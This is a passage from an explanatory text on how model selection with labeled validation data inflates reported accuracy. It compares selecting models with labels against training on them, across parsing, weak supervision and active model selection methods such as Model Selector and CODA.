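Fregonara and colleagues found that training on test data inflates accuracy much more than using it to choose among models. When they trained and tuned models directly on the test data, every architecture reached exactly 100 percent accuracy on both image benchmarks. In their main experiment, choosing among 30 settings by test accuracy, which takes at most 4.9 bits, usually inflated the score by less than the normal variation between runs. When they repeated that experiment for one network with 100 settings and larger datasets, selecting on the test set still gained nothing in 53 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent before.

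### The winner's curse

The overestimate is largest when the candidates are equally good, because chance alone then decides which one wins. Suppose 100 models, like the 1,500 in the earlier example, are all 80 percent accurate and make their mistakes independently. On 100 labeled drawings, each score has a standard error of 4 points. Under a normal approximation, the winner's score is on average 2.51 standard errors too high, or about 10 points. An exact calculation, which accounts for scores coming in whole drawings, gives 9.4 points. The bound allows 15.2 points because it also has to cover noisier scores.

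Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis, where people choose the alternative with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by it.

The team in this example loses no accuracy by picking the winner, because any other model would have done equally well. It goes wrong only if it treats the 90 percent score as the winner's true accuracy, or compares it with the score of a single rival model tested once.

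Selection can also replace a better model with a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured this by reanalyzing tuning runs from seven earlier studies. The setting with the best validation score can change during a search, and they checked whether an earlier leader would have done better on the test data than the final one. Among runs in which at least one leader measurably improved on the starting setting, the final leader was the best of the leaders in about 60 percent and worse than the starting setting in about 10 percent.

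### How tuning can copy the labels

The limit of $\ln K$ assumes that the pool was fixed before anyone looked at the validation labels. *Rethinking the Setting of Semi-supervised Learning on Graphs* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can go wrong when that assumption fails, even with ordinary hyperparameter tuning.

One of their datasets was Cora, a network of 2,708 documents linked by citations. The task is to sort the documents into seven classes. The usual split has 140 labeled documents for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Researchers may tune on the 500 validation labels but not train on them.

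Li and colleagues devised a procedure, ValidUtil, that follows this rule exactly. It adds 500 hyperparameters, each a guess at the class of one validation document, and the network trains on these guesses as if they were true labels. The guesses start as the network's own predictions. ValidUtil then takes one document at a time, trains a network with each of the seven possible classes as its label, and keeps the class that gives the highest validation accuracy.

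This works because a flexible enough network learns to reproduce almost any label it trains on. If the guess for a validation document is right, the network classifies that document correctly and its score tends to go up by one document, which tends not to happen if the guess is wrong. After about 3,500 training runs, most of the guesses match the true labels, so the final network in effect trains on nearly 640 labels instead of 140.

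| Test accuracy | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method on each dataset | 85.5 | 75.4 | 83.8 |
| GCN with ValidUtil | 85.8 | 76.0 | 83.8 |
| PPNP with ValidUtil | 85.8 | 77.3 | 84.7 |

GCN, an early and simple graph network, usually reaches about 81.5 percent accuracy on Cora, so ValidUtil raised its accuracy by 4.3 points. For some networks, adding only 20 to 60 of these hyperparameters produced a large jump. The gains are real, because the search didn't use the test labels, but they came from the validation labels rather than a better way of learning from unlabeled data. The researchers describe ValidUtil as a reduction to absurdity and don't propose using it.

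The bit count has to include every candidate the search might have produced, not just the networks it trained. Each new batch of candidates depends on the scores of earlier ones, so by the end of the search the candidates themselves contain most of the labels. A choice among 3,500 candidates takes 11.8 bits, but 500 guesses with seven options each can hold 1,404 bits, so $I$ in the bound can be as high as 973 nats. With 500 validation labels, that puts the limit on the expected overestimate at 98.6 points, which is too high to be useful.

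Arora and Zhang (2021) describe the general case in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. If researchers design $t$ models before testing any of them on $N$ examples, the largest error in the scores grows like $\sqrt{\log t/N}$. If they can look at each result before designing the next model, it can grow like $\sqrt{t/N}$. That is a worst case, and the error from an ordinary search over learning rates stays far below it. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, reviews ways to prevent this faster growth by limiting how much information the earlier stages of an analysis reveal.

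Li and colleagues suspect that normal hyperparameters already do some of what ValidUtil does. When they increased Cora's validation set from 100 to 500 labels, the test accuracy of five tuned networks rose by up to 1 to 3 points. However, a larger validation set would also help a team choose from a fixed pool of models, so we can't tell from this result how much label information got into the models in other ways. To address this, they propose a benchmark with a single set of labeled examples. Each method can set aside any number of them for validation, then train on all of them after tuning.

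### Dividing the credit

When a method adapts without labels and a validation set then picks the model, a simple calculation gives each a share of the improvement. Let $B$ be the accuracy of a baseline such as the source-only model, $R$ the average accuracy of the candidates (what a random pick would achieve on average) and $S$ the accuracy of the selected candidate. Then

$$S - B = \underbrace{(R - B)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{(S - R)}_{\text{selection}}$$

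The table applies this to four invented pools. The baseline is 60 percent accurate in each case, and the labels identify the best candidate.

| Accuracies in the pool | Random pick | Selected | Method's part | Selection's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72, 73, 74, 75, 76 | 74 | 76 | +14 | +2 |
| 50, 58, 66, 70, 76 | 64 | 76 | +4 | +12 |
| The same five and five failed runs at 2 | 33 | 76 | −27 | +43 |
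| 99 models at 60 and one at 90 | 60.3 | 90 | +0.3 | +29.7 |

A paper could report a 16-point gain for either of the first two pools, but a team with no labels that picks a model at random can expect a gain of 14 points from the first and only 4 from the second.

All three accuracies must come from labels not used in the selection. Otherwise the winner's curse inflates the measured gain from selection, and choosing among the 100 equally good models would appear to add about 10 points when it adds none.

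The third pool shows that the split depends on how the researchers searched. Adding five failed runs changes neither the method nor the selected model, but it turns the method's part from a gain of 4 points into a loss of 27. Real searches include such failures, like the adapted clip-art models with 1.5 percent accuracy. Replacing the random pick with the method's default setting, which most users would try first, can reduce the problem.

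The split is most misleading for the fourth pool. It credits almost none of the gain to the method, yet without the method there would have been no 90 percent model to select. The cat-and-dog classifier and its reverse have the same problem. Their average accuracy is 50 percent, the same as random guessing, so the split credits the whole 40-point gain to selection. But if training had produced only a random guesser and its reverse, choosing between them would have gained nothing.

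In a second comparison, the researchers can give the baseline its own pool of models, perhaps by varying the source-only model's learning rate and random seed, and select from it with the same labels. If all those models are 60 percent accurate, selection leaves the baseline at 60, and the method's advantage is 30 points with labels and 0.3 points without them. The first figure applies to users who will have labels, and the second to those who won't. Ericsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they selected source-only and adapted models by the same rule.

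### Choices made before the search began

A drawback of using the default setting is that somebody had to choose it. Researchers who pick among 30 settings can count 4.9 bits for that choice, but they also took a network architecture, a training schedule and a sensible range for each hyperparameter from earlier papers. Some of those choices became standard because they had scored well on the same benchmark.

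Arora and Zhang propose a way to count these inherited bits. They imagine an expert referee who knows everything published before the test set was created and nothing published since. The count is the length of the shortest description that would let this referee reproduce the result. A long-established technique such as momentum, which smooths successive training steps, takes only a few words to describe. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, needs a full explanation because it came later and may have become popular by doing well on that test set. The description can leave out the values of the network's parameters, since the referee retrains the network from a new random start.

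Arora and Zhang applied this to ResNet-152, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its description takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how one measures English text and on whether the referee already knows AlexNet, an influential earlier network. ResNet-152 had an error of 4.49 percent on 50,000 test images, where an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. They calculate that the true error is at most 7.39 percent using the shortest description, or 9.49 percent using the longest. Descriptions of these lengths correspond to a pool of at least $2^{426}$ models, but with so many test images the score could still be off by no more than 5 points.

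These are upper limits, and the actual effect seems to be smaller. Fregonara and colleagues review studies that rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets from scratch. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet, but largely because the new images were different, and the models kept their ranking. Arora and Zhang add that models from before ImageNet existed had a similar drop, which overfitting to its test set can't explain.

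That evidence is about whether scores are too high, and it comes from ordinary supervised learning. In domain adaptation, inherited choices raise a separate problem because they may depend on target labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Researchers might take an algorithm whose settings came from oracle selection, keep its published value of $\lambda$, choose checkpoints with a label-free validator and test on Office-Home again. They would use no target labels themselves, but their results would still depend on the Office-Home labels used to set $\lambda$. To measure how the method performs without target labels, they would have to test it on a target domain that wasn't used to choose the algorithm or its defaults.

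## Training on the validation labels instead of selecting with them

Measuring how much selection contributed to a gain doesn't show whether the labels would have helped more as training data. To test that, researchers train an ordinary supervised model, the train-on-the-labels baseline, on the labels the method used only for selection. They then compare it with the method's selected model on fresh examples. If the baseline performs better, anyone who has the labels would do better without the method. If it performs worse, the method learned something from its unlabeled or weakly labeled data that the baseline couldn't learn from the labels.

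A fair test gives the baseline no extra labels for setting its learning rate and stopping time. In the parsing experiments below, the researchers held back a few of the labels for this purpose. In the weak supervision experiments, they fixed every setting in advance.

### Parsing with 15, 55 and 1,700 labeled sentences

Constituency parsing divides a sentence into nested phrases. In "the cat chased the dog", the phrases are "the cat", "the dog" and "chased the dog". An unsupervised parser learns to find such phrases from plain text. Researchers score it by F1, which combines the share of its phrases that are correct (precision, $P$) with the share of the correct phrases that it finds (recall, $R$):

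$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A trivial rule that always splits off the first word gives "cat chased the dog", "chased the dog" and "the dog". Two of these three phrases are correct, out of three correct phrases in total, so $F_1$ is 66.7 percent. *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models* (Zeng and Xiong, 2022) reports that this right-branching rule scores 39.8 on the usual test set of Wall Street Journal sentences.

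Researchers in unsupervised constituency parsing commonly tuned their parsers on 1,700 sentences with hand-annotated parse trees. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) retuned four unsupervised parsers with 0, 15, 55 and 1,700 of these sentences. With no labels, they chose the model that best predicted or reconstructed held-out text. They also trained an existing supervised parser on the same labeled sentences, keeping 5 of the 15, 5 of the 55 and 100 of the 1,700 for validation. The supervised parser also used unlabeled data, because it started from word representations learned from newspaper text.

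| F1 on the test set | 0 labels | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN, selected | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DIORA, selected | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Compound PCFG, selected | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM, selected | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Supervised parser | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| With augmentation | – | 52.5 | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| With augmentation and self-training | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

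Selecting with 15 labels worked better than training on them. ON-LSTM, a language model whose internal signals indicate where to split a sentence, scored 51.5, while the supervised parser scored 42.1. The supervised parser was ahead by 4.4 points with 55 labels and by 29.2 with 1,700. ON-LSTM gained only half a point from 15 labels to 1,700, because selection can't do better than the best candidate in the pool, however many labels it uses.

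Two additions, data augmentation and self-training, made training competitive even with 15 labels. Augmentation replaces a phrase in one labeled sentence with a random phrase from another, whether or not the result is grammatical, until there are 10,000 training sentences. In self-training, the parser predicts trees for unlabeled sentences, and a new parser trains on those trees. After five rounds of self-training, the score reached 53.4.

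The comparison behind the 1.9-point lead over ON-LSTM isn't quite fair, because self-training needs no labels and the unsupervised parsers can use it too. Shi and colleagues tested both parsers with self-training on another part of the corpus, using 15 labels. Self-training raised ON-LSTM from 50.2 to 52.1 and the supervised parser with augmentation from 53.3 to 56.6, so the supervised parser was still ahead. Augmentation helped the unsupervised parsers much less. With 10,000 sentences made from all 1,700 labeled ones, Compound PCFG gained 3.0 points, but ON-LSTM lost 3.8.

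### What the labels contributed to the parsers

Dividing credit for a gain between the method and the selection requires a score for a typical candidate. Here the model chosen without labels can replace the random pick, since a team without labels would ship that model. The baseline is the right-branching rule. DIORA, which learns by reconstructing words from the phrases around them, beats the rule by 6.8 points without labels, and selecting with 15 labels adds 1.1, so most of its gain comes from the method. ON-LSTM is 0.8 points below the rule without labels, and selection adds 12.5, so selection accounts for more than its entire gain over the rule.

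ON-LSTM may depend on labels because, as Zeng and Xiong point out, it needs labeled trees to determine which of its layers to read the phrases from. The quality of its text predictions can't be used to choose the layer, since it is the same whichever layer one reads. The supervised parser did much worse when trained on the same 15 labeled sentences, so ON-LSTM must have learned a good deal about phrases from plain text, even though labels were needed to extract that knowledge.

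Compound PCFG, which learns a probabilistic grammar, had the same score with any number of labels. Its inventors had reported a much better result, which Zeng and Xiong list as 52.4. The only major difference was that the inventors kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the others with a single symbol, while Shi and colleagues kept all 35,000 in the experiment above. About 80 percent of the occurrences of rare words are nouns or adjectives, so merging them may act as a useful grouping. Vocabulary size had a large effect on all the parsers, although few researchers had treated it as a hyperparameter. Selecting with 1,700 labels didn't help Compound PCFG because no candidate had the smaller vocabulary. In a separate comparison with the smaller vocabulary, the supervised parser was already ahead of all four unsupervised ones at 15 labels.

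The F1 scores may also understate how good the unsupervised parsers are. A treebank, a collection of hand-drawn trees, follows conventions that other reasonable analyses might not share. For example, if a treebank treats "the big dog" as one flat phrase, a parser that also groups "big dog" loses points for it. A supervised parser can learn these conventions from labeled trees, which may explain part of its rise from 42.1 to 81.2. Shi and colleagues suggest testing parsers on a practical task such as machine translation, where matching the treebank doesn't matter.

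That caveat matters for judging how good the unsupervised parsers are, but not for deciding how to compare methods that use labels. The researchers propose two kinds of comparison for future work. In the first, no method uses labels for any purpose, including tuning. In the second, all methods use as few labels as possible, and every paper also reports results for a supervised parser trained on the same examples.

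### Weak supervision without clean labels

Weak supervision papers can use true labels, usually called clean labels, to choose settings, and this use is easy to overlook. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) train only on the weakly labeled examples whose labels agree with those of similar examples. Finding these examples takes no clean labels, but the researchers use accuracy on a clean validation set to choose among ten values for the share of examples to keep. They report gains of up to 19 points. Choosing among ten values uses at most 3.3 bits of information from the clean labels, but a team needs clean labels to choose this way, and it could train on them instead.

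*Weaker Than You Think* tests this alternative on eight English text datasets from the WRENCH benchmark. Four are for classifying news topics, reviews or questions, two are for identifying the relation between two things in a sentence, and two are for finding names. The weak labels come mostly from simple rules such as keyword searches. The five methods range from plain fine-tuning on the weak labels to COSINE, in which a model repeatedly retrains on its own confident predictions. All five start from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

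The researchers measured each method's gain over the weak labels themselves. Since the rules can label new examples too, a model that is no more accurate than the rules isn't worth deploying. With $P_{\text{method}}$ as the model's score and $P_{\text{weak}}$ as the rules' score on the test set, the relative gain is

$$G = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}$$

The study compared three ways of choosing each method's settings and stopping time: with clean validation labels, with weak validation labels from the same rules, and with no validation set, using random settings. With clean labels, every method beat the rules on average. With weak labels, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with random settings.

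Here too, almost all of the gain over the rules comes from selection, because a method with random settings is about as accurate as the rules.

Selecting with weak labels probably fails because it favors models that copy the rules' mistakes. When RoBERTa was trained on weak labels, its predictions at first matched the true labels better than the weak ones, probably because pretraining had led it to favor general language patterns over keywords. Later, its predictions drifted toward the weak labels. A clean validation set shows when to stop training, but a weak one keeps scoring the model higher as it learns the mistakes.

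The comparison may have favored the rules on some datasets. *Weaker Than You Think* reports 55.1 percent accuracy for the weak labels on ChemProt, a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins. *Stronger Than You Think* gives the same figure for only the 86 percent of test examples that the rules cover, and 49.0 percent for the full test set with random guesses on the rest. If gains were measured against the higher figure, the methods' failure without clean labels could look worse than it was, because the rules don't reach that accuracy on the full test set. But this can't explain why selecting with weak labels was no better than choosing at random.

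### Training on a few clean labels

A handful of clean labels was usually enough to restore the gain. Adding more labels for selection typically helped until the benefit leveled off at about 30 per class, or 200 sentences for the name-finding tasks. Earlier benchmarks had used thousands of labeled examples.

The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa directly on the same clean labels. They drew its settings at random from published ranges and used the same settings for every dataset. They always trained for 6,000 steps, so they needed no labels to choose a stopping time, and the extra steps did not hurt performance. On the full validation sets, this baseline beat all the weak supervision methods in all but one case.

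With smaller sets, COSINE did better at five labels per class, but 10 to 20 were often enough for fine-tuning to match it on the topic, review, question and relation tasks. On one of the two name-finding tasks, fine-tuning needed only 50 labeled sentences. On the other, OntoNotes, which has 18 kinds of name, it needed 400, still just 0.3 percent of the number of weakly labeled sentences COSINE trained on.

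*Stronger Than You Think* repeated part of this experiment with a simple weak supervision method, using clean labels to decide when to stop training. The table shows the accuracies on five datasets. "Both" means training on the weak labels and then on the clean ones.

| Dataset (classes) | Select, 5 per class | Train, 5 | Both, 5 | Select, 50 per class | Train, 50 | Both, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
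| AGNews (4) | 86.3 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| Yelp (2) | 84.3 | 76.7 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| IMDb (2) | 81.9 | 63.0 | 79.4 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
| TREC (6) | 66.2 | 60.3 | 81.5 | 67.8 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt (10) | 51.8 | 42.0 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 70.7 | 73.7 |

Selecting did better on all five datasets with five labels per class, and training did better on all five with 50. The change came almost entirely from the trained models, which improved by 11 to 31 points. The selected models improved by 6.5 points on ChemProt and by less than 3 on the others. Some of the averages vary by several points between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the differences on TREC are far too large for this variation to explain.

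Using the labels for both selection and training is often better still. *Weaker Than You Think* trained its models on weak labels, using clean labels for validation, and then continued training on the clean labels. The simplest method gained the most from this extra step, after which it matched or beat COSINE and another sophisticated method on every task, even with the smallest sets of clean labels. With 50 clean labels per class, however, training on the weak labels first added less than a point over training on the clean labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

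The extra step worked mainly because some clean labels contradicted the rules. Accuracy was highest when about half of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels, and it fell substantially when more than about 70 percent did. A clean label that matches the weak label adds little and may reinforce the rule's bias.

How many labels training needs to beat selecting also depends on the model's pretraining. *Losses over Labels* (2022) included a baseline trained on 10 to 100 validation labels per class. The paper's weak supervision method beat that baseline at detecting spam in YouTube comments. Its models used the words in each text without a pretrained language model, so the baseline had to learn which words matter from the labels alone. *Weaker Than You Think* acknowledges that weak supervision may be more useful in languages that lack a strong pretrained model.

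### The case for weak labels on harder tasks

*Stronger Than You Think*, a January 2025 reply, argues that weak supervision looked useless because the benchmarks were too easy and their labeling rules were badly written. The benchmarks had few, fairly balanced classes and needed little expert knowledge. In practice, people often use weak supervision when labeling even a few examples of every class is hard.

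Its benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has five text classification tasks. In Banking77, the task is to sort bank customers' questions into 77 intents, using 209 keyword rules. In Amazon31, it is to sort product reviews into 31 categories. In Claude9, it is to identify eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service, using rules written by a law student. Over 90 percent of the Claude9 sentences belong to a ninth class, for sentences with none of these clauses. MASSIVE contains requests to voice assistants in many languages, classified into either 18 broad or 60 narrow intents. The last task is ChemProt with better rules.

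For each task, the researchers measured how many clean labels it took for training on those labels alone to match weak supervision. They tried weak supervision with the clean labels used only to decide when to stop training, and with the clean labels also used as training data, and took the better result. The crossover came before 200 labels on four of six older datasets, and after 1,000 on Banking77 and Amazon31. On Claude9, training on clean labels alone never matched weak supervision, even with all 200 validation labels.

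The next table compares training on weak labels and then clean ones with training on clean labels alone, using either a quarter of each validation set or all of it. Scores are accuracies, except on Claude9, where they are F1 averaged over the classes because a model could be over 90 percent accurate without finding a single unfair clause.

| Task | Labels | Weak, then clean | Clean only | Labels | Weak, then clean | Clean only |
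|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 250 | 75.2 | 57.1 | 1,000 | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| Amazon31 | 1,450 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 5,805 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| Claude9 | 50 | 34.5 | 16.5 | 200 | 58.2 | 34.7 |
| ChemProt, new rules | 401 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 1,607 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| MASSIVE, 18 intents | 508 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 2,033 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

Weak labels clearly helped on Banking77 and Claude9. On Amazon31 the crossover is late, but only because the two curves are so close. A team with 1,450 labels would gain 0.7 points from the weak labels, after writing the labeling rules.

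The two papers' results disagree less when labels are counted per class. Banking77's 1,000 labels are about 13 per class, not far from the 10 to 20 at which fine-tuning often caught up on the older datasets. In a random sample of 200 labeled sentences from Claude9, fewer than 20 labels fall on the eight kinds of unfair clause, or about two for each. That is very little to train on, whereas a rule can describe an unfair clause even if the sample doesn't contain one. Labels per class don't explain the result on ChemProt, where weak labels still added 4 points with about 40 labels per class.

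The quality of the rules also matters. For ChemProt, the researchers consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience, removed rules that were too general, and added a check to other rules for the distance between the chemical and the protein in the text. The new rules covered slightly fewer examples, but their precision rose from 55 to 63 percent. The crossover measured by F1 moved from about 800 labels to about 1,600, though the gain in accuracy was smaller.

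Rules written for one language can also be reused for another. The researchers machine-translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English, applied the existing English rules, and trained models in the original languages on the resulting labels. The crossovers again came after more than 1,000 labels. In a Norwegian test where even unlabeled text was scarce, the crossover came after more than 1,500. The requests in MASSIVE are translations of one another, so the benefit may be smaller where speakers of different languages ask for different things.

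Writing the rules also required clean labels. For most tasks, the rule writers looked for patterns in about 250 labeled examples (24 for Claude9), which aren't included in the crossover counts. A team with only 60 labeled bank questions couldn't have written its rules this way, so results with so few labels overstate the benefit of weak supervision. This is less of a problem with 500 labels, because a team could study 250 of them to write rules and then train on all 500. Weak supervision still led on Banking77 with 500 labels, by 82.2 to 75.2 percent.

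The reply also compared its models with GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, which did poorly on Claude9 and ChemProt but well on Amazon31. A team with similar tasks today would want to repeat the comparison with a current model before writing rules or buying many labels.

The table above compares training on clean labels with and without training on weak labels first. Training on weak labels first helps on tasks that have good rules and many or rare classes. This doesn't support using clean labels only for selection, since both sides of the comparison train on them. On most of the datasets in *Weaker Than You Think*, a few dozen clean labels per class still help more when used for training than for selection. The YouTube comments in *Losses over Labels* were an exception, but the models there did not start from a pretrained language model.

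### When selecting is the better use of labels

In these experiments, selecting a model with the labels worked better than training on them when labels were very scarce, such as 15 parsed sentences or five examples per class. Sets this small are enough to rule out bad candidates, but usually not to train a good model. Selection can remain better with more labels if the pool already contains a good candidate.

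Zeng and Xiong found such a pool inside BERT, a pretrained language model. BERT has 144 components called attention heads, each of which computes how strongly every word in a sentence relates to every other. The simpler of their two parsers splits a sentence where neighboring stretches of words are most weakly connected, then splits each part the same way. The other, UPIO, also measures how strongly the words within each stretch are connected. Each head gives different trees, and the quality of the trees varies greatly, even between heads in the same layer.

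Averaging all 144 heads, which requires no labels, gave F1 scores of about 39 to 42. Scoring the heads on a single labeled tree and averaging the best ten raised F1 to above 49, and using up to 320 trees didn't improve it significantly. One labeled tree helps this much because a tree over 20 words involves 19 decisions about where to split. Averaging ten heads probably also limits the harm from choosing a few of them badly.

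The table compares the selected heads with an ordinary supervised parser built on the same BERT model and with FPIO, which builds trees as UPIO does but retrains the two sets of weights that determine how strongly words relate. Selecting the heads used five labeled trees, and FPIO used five in addition to its training trees. Each score is the F1 of the method's best run.

| Training trees | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
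|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads (no training trees) | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary supervised parser | 32.8 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| FPIO | 57.4 | 61.6 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

The ordinary parser needed about 40 trees to match heads selected with five, but FPIO did much better than those heads with only ten. FPIO has an advantage over the ordinary parser because it starts with a representation that already contains much of the sentence structure and changes only a small part of it. So even when a pool contains a good candidate, a team should check whether it can train that candidate further before using the labels only for selection.

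The team with the drawings is in a similar position. If its 200 labeled drawings show ten kinds of animal equally often, it has 20 labels per class, about the number at which training on the labels began to beat selecting with them on many of the text datasets. But its candidate models might be better than those in the text methods' pools, because they have already learned to recognize the same animals from labeled photographs. The team could use 50 labels to choose an adapted model, fine-tune a copy of it on another 100 for a fixed number of steps, and compare the copy with the original on the last 50. If fine-tuning raises accuracy by 10 points and exactly one of the two versions is right on 20 percent of drawings, about 30 labels would give a 90 percent chance of picking the better version.

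## Choosing which examples to label

Most of those 30 labels would not help the comparison, because the original model and its fine-tuned copy are both right or both wrong on 80 percent of the drawings. The team can avoid labeling many of these drawings by first running both models on the unlabeled set, then labeling drawings where their predictions differ.

### Labeling only the disagreements

The same applies to a whole pool of candidates. If they all give the same answer for a drawing, they are all right or all wrong, so labeling the drawing can't change their ranking.

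Take the earlier pair of models that were 2 points apart. Only model A was right on 6 percent of drawings and only model B on 4 percent, and a conclusive comparison needed about 960 random labels. Suppose the two models give the same answer on the other 90 percent. If the team draws its sample only from the drawings where they differ, A is right on 60 percent of the sample and B on 40 percent. The average difference is then 0.2 instead of 0.02, and the same formula gives

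$$n > \frac{3.84\,(1-0.2^2)}{0.2^2} \approx 92$$

This is about a tenth of the labels. The saving is smaller if the models sometimes give two different wrong answers, because labeling those drawings doesn't help show which model is more accurate.

In a pool of 1,500 candidates, all of them may rarely agree, but some disagreements are much more useful than others. Labeling a drawing that splits the pool in half tests every candidate, whereas the label mainly tests one candidate if only that one differs from the rest. If one candidate never made a mistake, the team could find it by discarding every model that got a label wrong, and 11 labels would be enough if each drawing split the remaining candidates evenly. Real candidates all make mistakes, so this could eliminate the best one. A safer method lowers a candidate's probability of being the best after each error.

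### Updating the odds after each label

Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) took this approach with Model Selector, an algorithm they introduced in *All models are wrong, some are useful*. It needs only the candidates' predicted classes, so it also works with models whose internals are hidden. It first gives all $K$ candidates the same probability, $1/K$, of being the best. It also assumes that the best model is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. It then repeats three steps until the labeling budget runs out:

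1. For each unlabeled example, work out how each possible label would change the candidates' probabilities.
2. Request the label that should leave the least uncertainty about which candidate is best, as measured by entropy.
3. Multiply the probability of each candidate that was right by $1-\epsilon$ and of each that was wrong by $\epsilon$, then rescale so that they add up to 1.

At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest accuracy on the labeled examples.

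Suppose there are four candidates, each with a probability of 25 percent, and $\epsilon$ is 0.4. If two of them classify a drawing as a cat and two as a dog, its label raises the probability of each correct candidate to 30 percent and lowers that of the others to 20. This reduces the entropy by about 0.03 bits. A drawing that splits the candidates three to one reduces it by about 0.02 bits on average, and a drawing that all four classify the same way doesn't reduce it at all.

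These changes are deliberately small. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one label would multiply the probability of a correct candidate relative to an incorrect one by nine, and a few lucky predictions could determine the choice. The values that worked best were between 0.36 and 0.50. At 0.45 the factor is 1.2, and at 0.5 it is 1, which makes the method equivalent to random sampling.

The researchers chose $\epsilon$ without true labels, mostly by using the candidates' majority vote instead. Their value was within 0.01 of the one they would have chosen with true labels. But the vote was a poor guide to the best model, since the candidate that agreed with it most was 1.0 to 15.9 points less accurate than the best one.

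Okanovic and colleagues tested Model Selector on 18 collections of image, text and sensor-data classifiers, more than 1,500 models in all. It needed up to 94.15 percent fewer labels than the strongest of five other methods to find the best model in every repetition of the experiment. This criterion is strict, since picking a model 0.1 points below the best counts as a failure.

Model Selector's advantage shrinks when near misses count as successes. To get within one point of the best model, it saved at most 72.41 percent of the labels, with a median of about 43 percent, and it needed more labels than the best competing method on three of the 18 collections. To get within five points, it needed more on 11. This comparison is demanding because the best competitor could be a different method each time. Still, Model Selector helped most in telling the best model from close rivals, where a wrong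 choice loses the least accuracy. Simpler rules often did as well at avoiding bad models. One such rule is uncertainty sampling, which labels the examples on which the candidates' votes are most evenly spread.

### Starting from the consensus

Model Selector starts by treating every model as equally likely to be the best, and it ignores the class of each labeled example. CODA, which Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) presented in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, uses both prior information about the models and the class of each labeled example.

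CODA first adds up all the candidates' predicted probabilities for each example and takes the class with the highest total as a provisional label. It then compares each candidate's predictions with these labels to fill in that candidate's confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. CODA gives this comparison only partial weight, combining it with a default assumption of 50 percent accuracy in every class. This produces a probability distribution for each row of the matrix, and CODA uses these to derive a distribution for each candidate's overall accuracy.

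If $f_k(x)$ is the probability density of accuracy $x$ for candidate $k$, and $F_l(x)$ is the probability that candidate $l$ has an accuracy of at most $x$, then candidate $k$ is the best with probability

$$P_{\text{best}}(k) = \int_0^1 f_k(x)\prod_{l\neq k}F_l(x)\,dx$$

The integral runs over every accuracy that candidate $k$ might have, multiplying the density at each accuracy by the probability that no other candidate does better. Like Model Selector, CODA then requests the label that should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.

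Each new label updates the row for its class in every candidate's matrix. Suppose a candidate's row for cats has a weight of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", which implies 75 percent accuracy on cats. If the candidate mistakes a newly labeled cat for a dog, a standard update would add 1 to the second weight and lower the estimate to 60 percent. CODA adds only 0.01 by default, which lowers the estimate to 74.8 percent. The new estimate applies to every drawing of a cat, so one label also affects CODA's inferences about unlabeled drawings.

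Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models. They added up the selection gap over the first 100 labels, and CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best. They report that it reduced the labeling needed to find the best model by more than 70 percent compared with the previous best method.

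Twelve of the tasks come from DomainNet126, and each has a pool of 200 checkpoints from ten UDA algorithms. The table gives the average selection gap on these tasks, in points. EnsV uses no labels and picks the checkpoint that agrees most with the combined predictions of the whole pool.

| Method | No target labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEV | 17.5 | – | – |
| Target entropy | 4.4 | – | – |
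| Source accuracy | 2.4 | – | – |
| EnsV | 2.0 | – | – |
| Random labels | – | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Model Selector | – | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| CODA | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

With no labels, CODA already did slightly better than selecting with 100 random labels. On 11 of the 12 tasks, its selection gap was the same after 50 labels as with none, so its early lead here came from the consensus. Model Selector had caught up by 100 labels.

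Kay and colleagues say that CODA without labels matched or beat earlier label-free methods on 20 of the 26 tasks. On ten of these, however, they could compare it only with EnsV, and the two tied on nine.

### When the consensus is wrong

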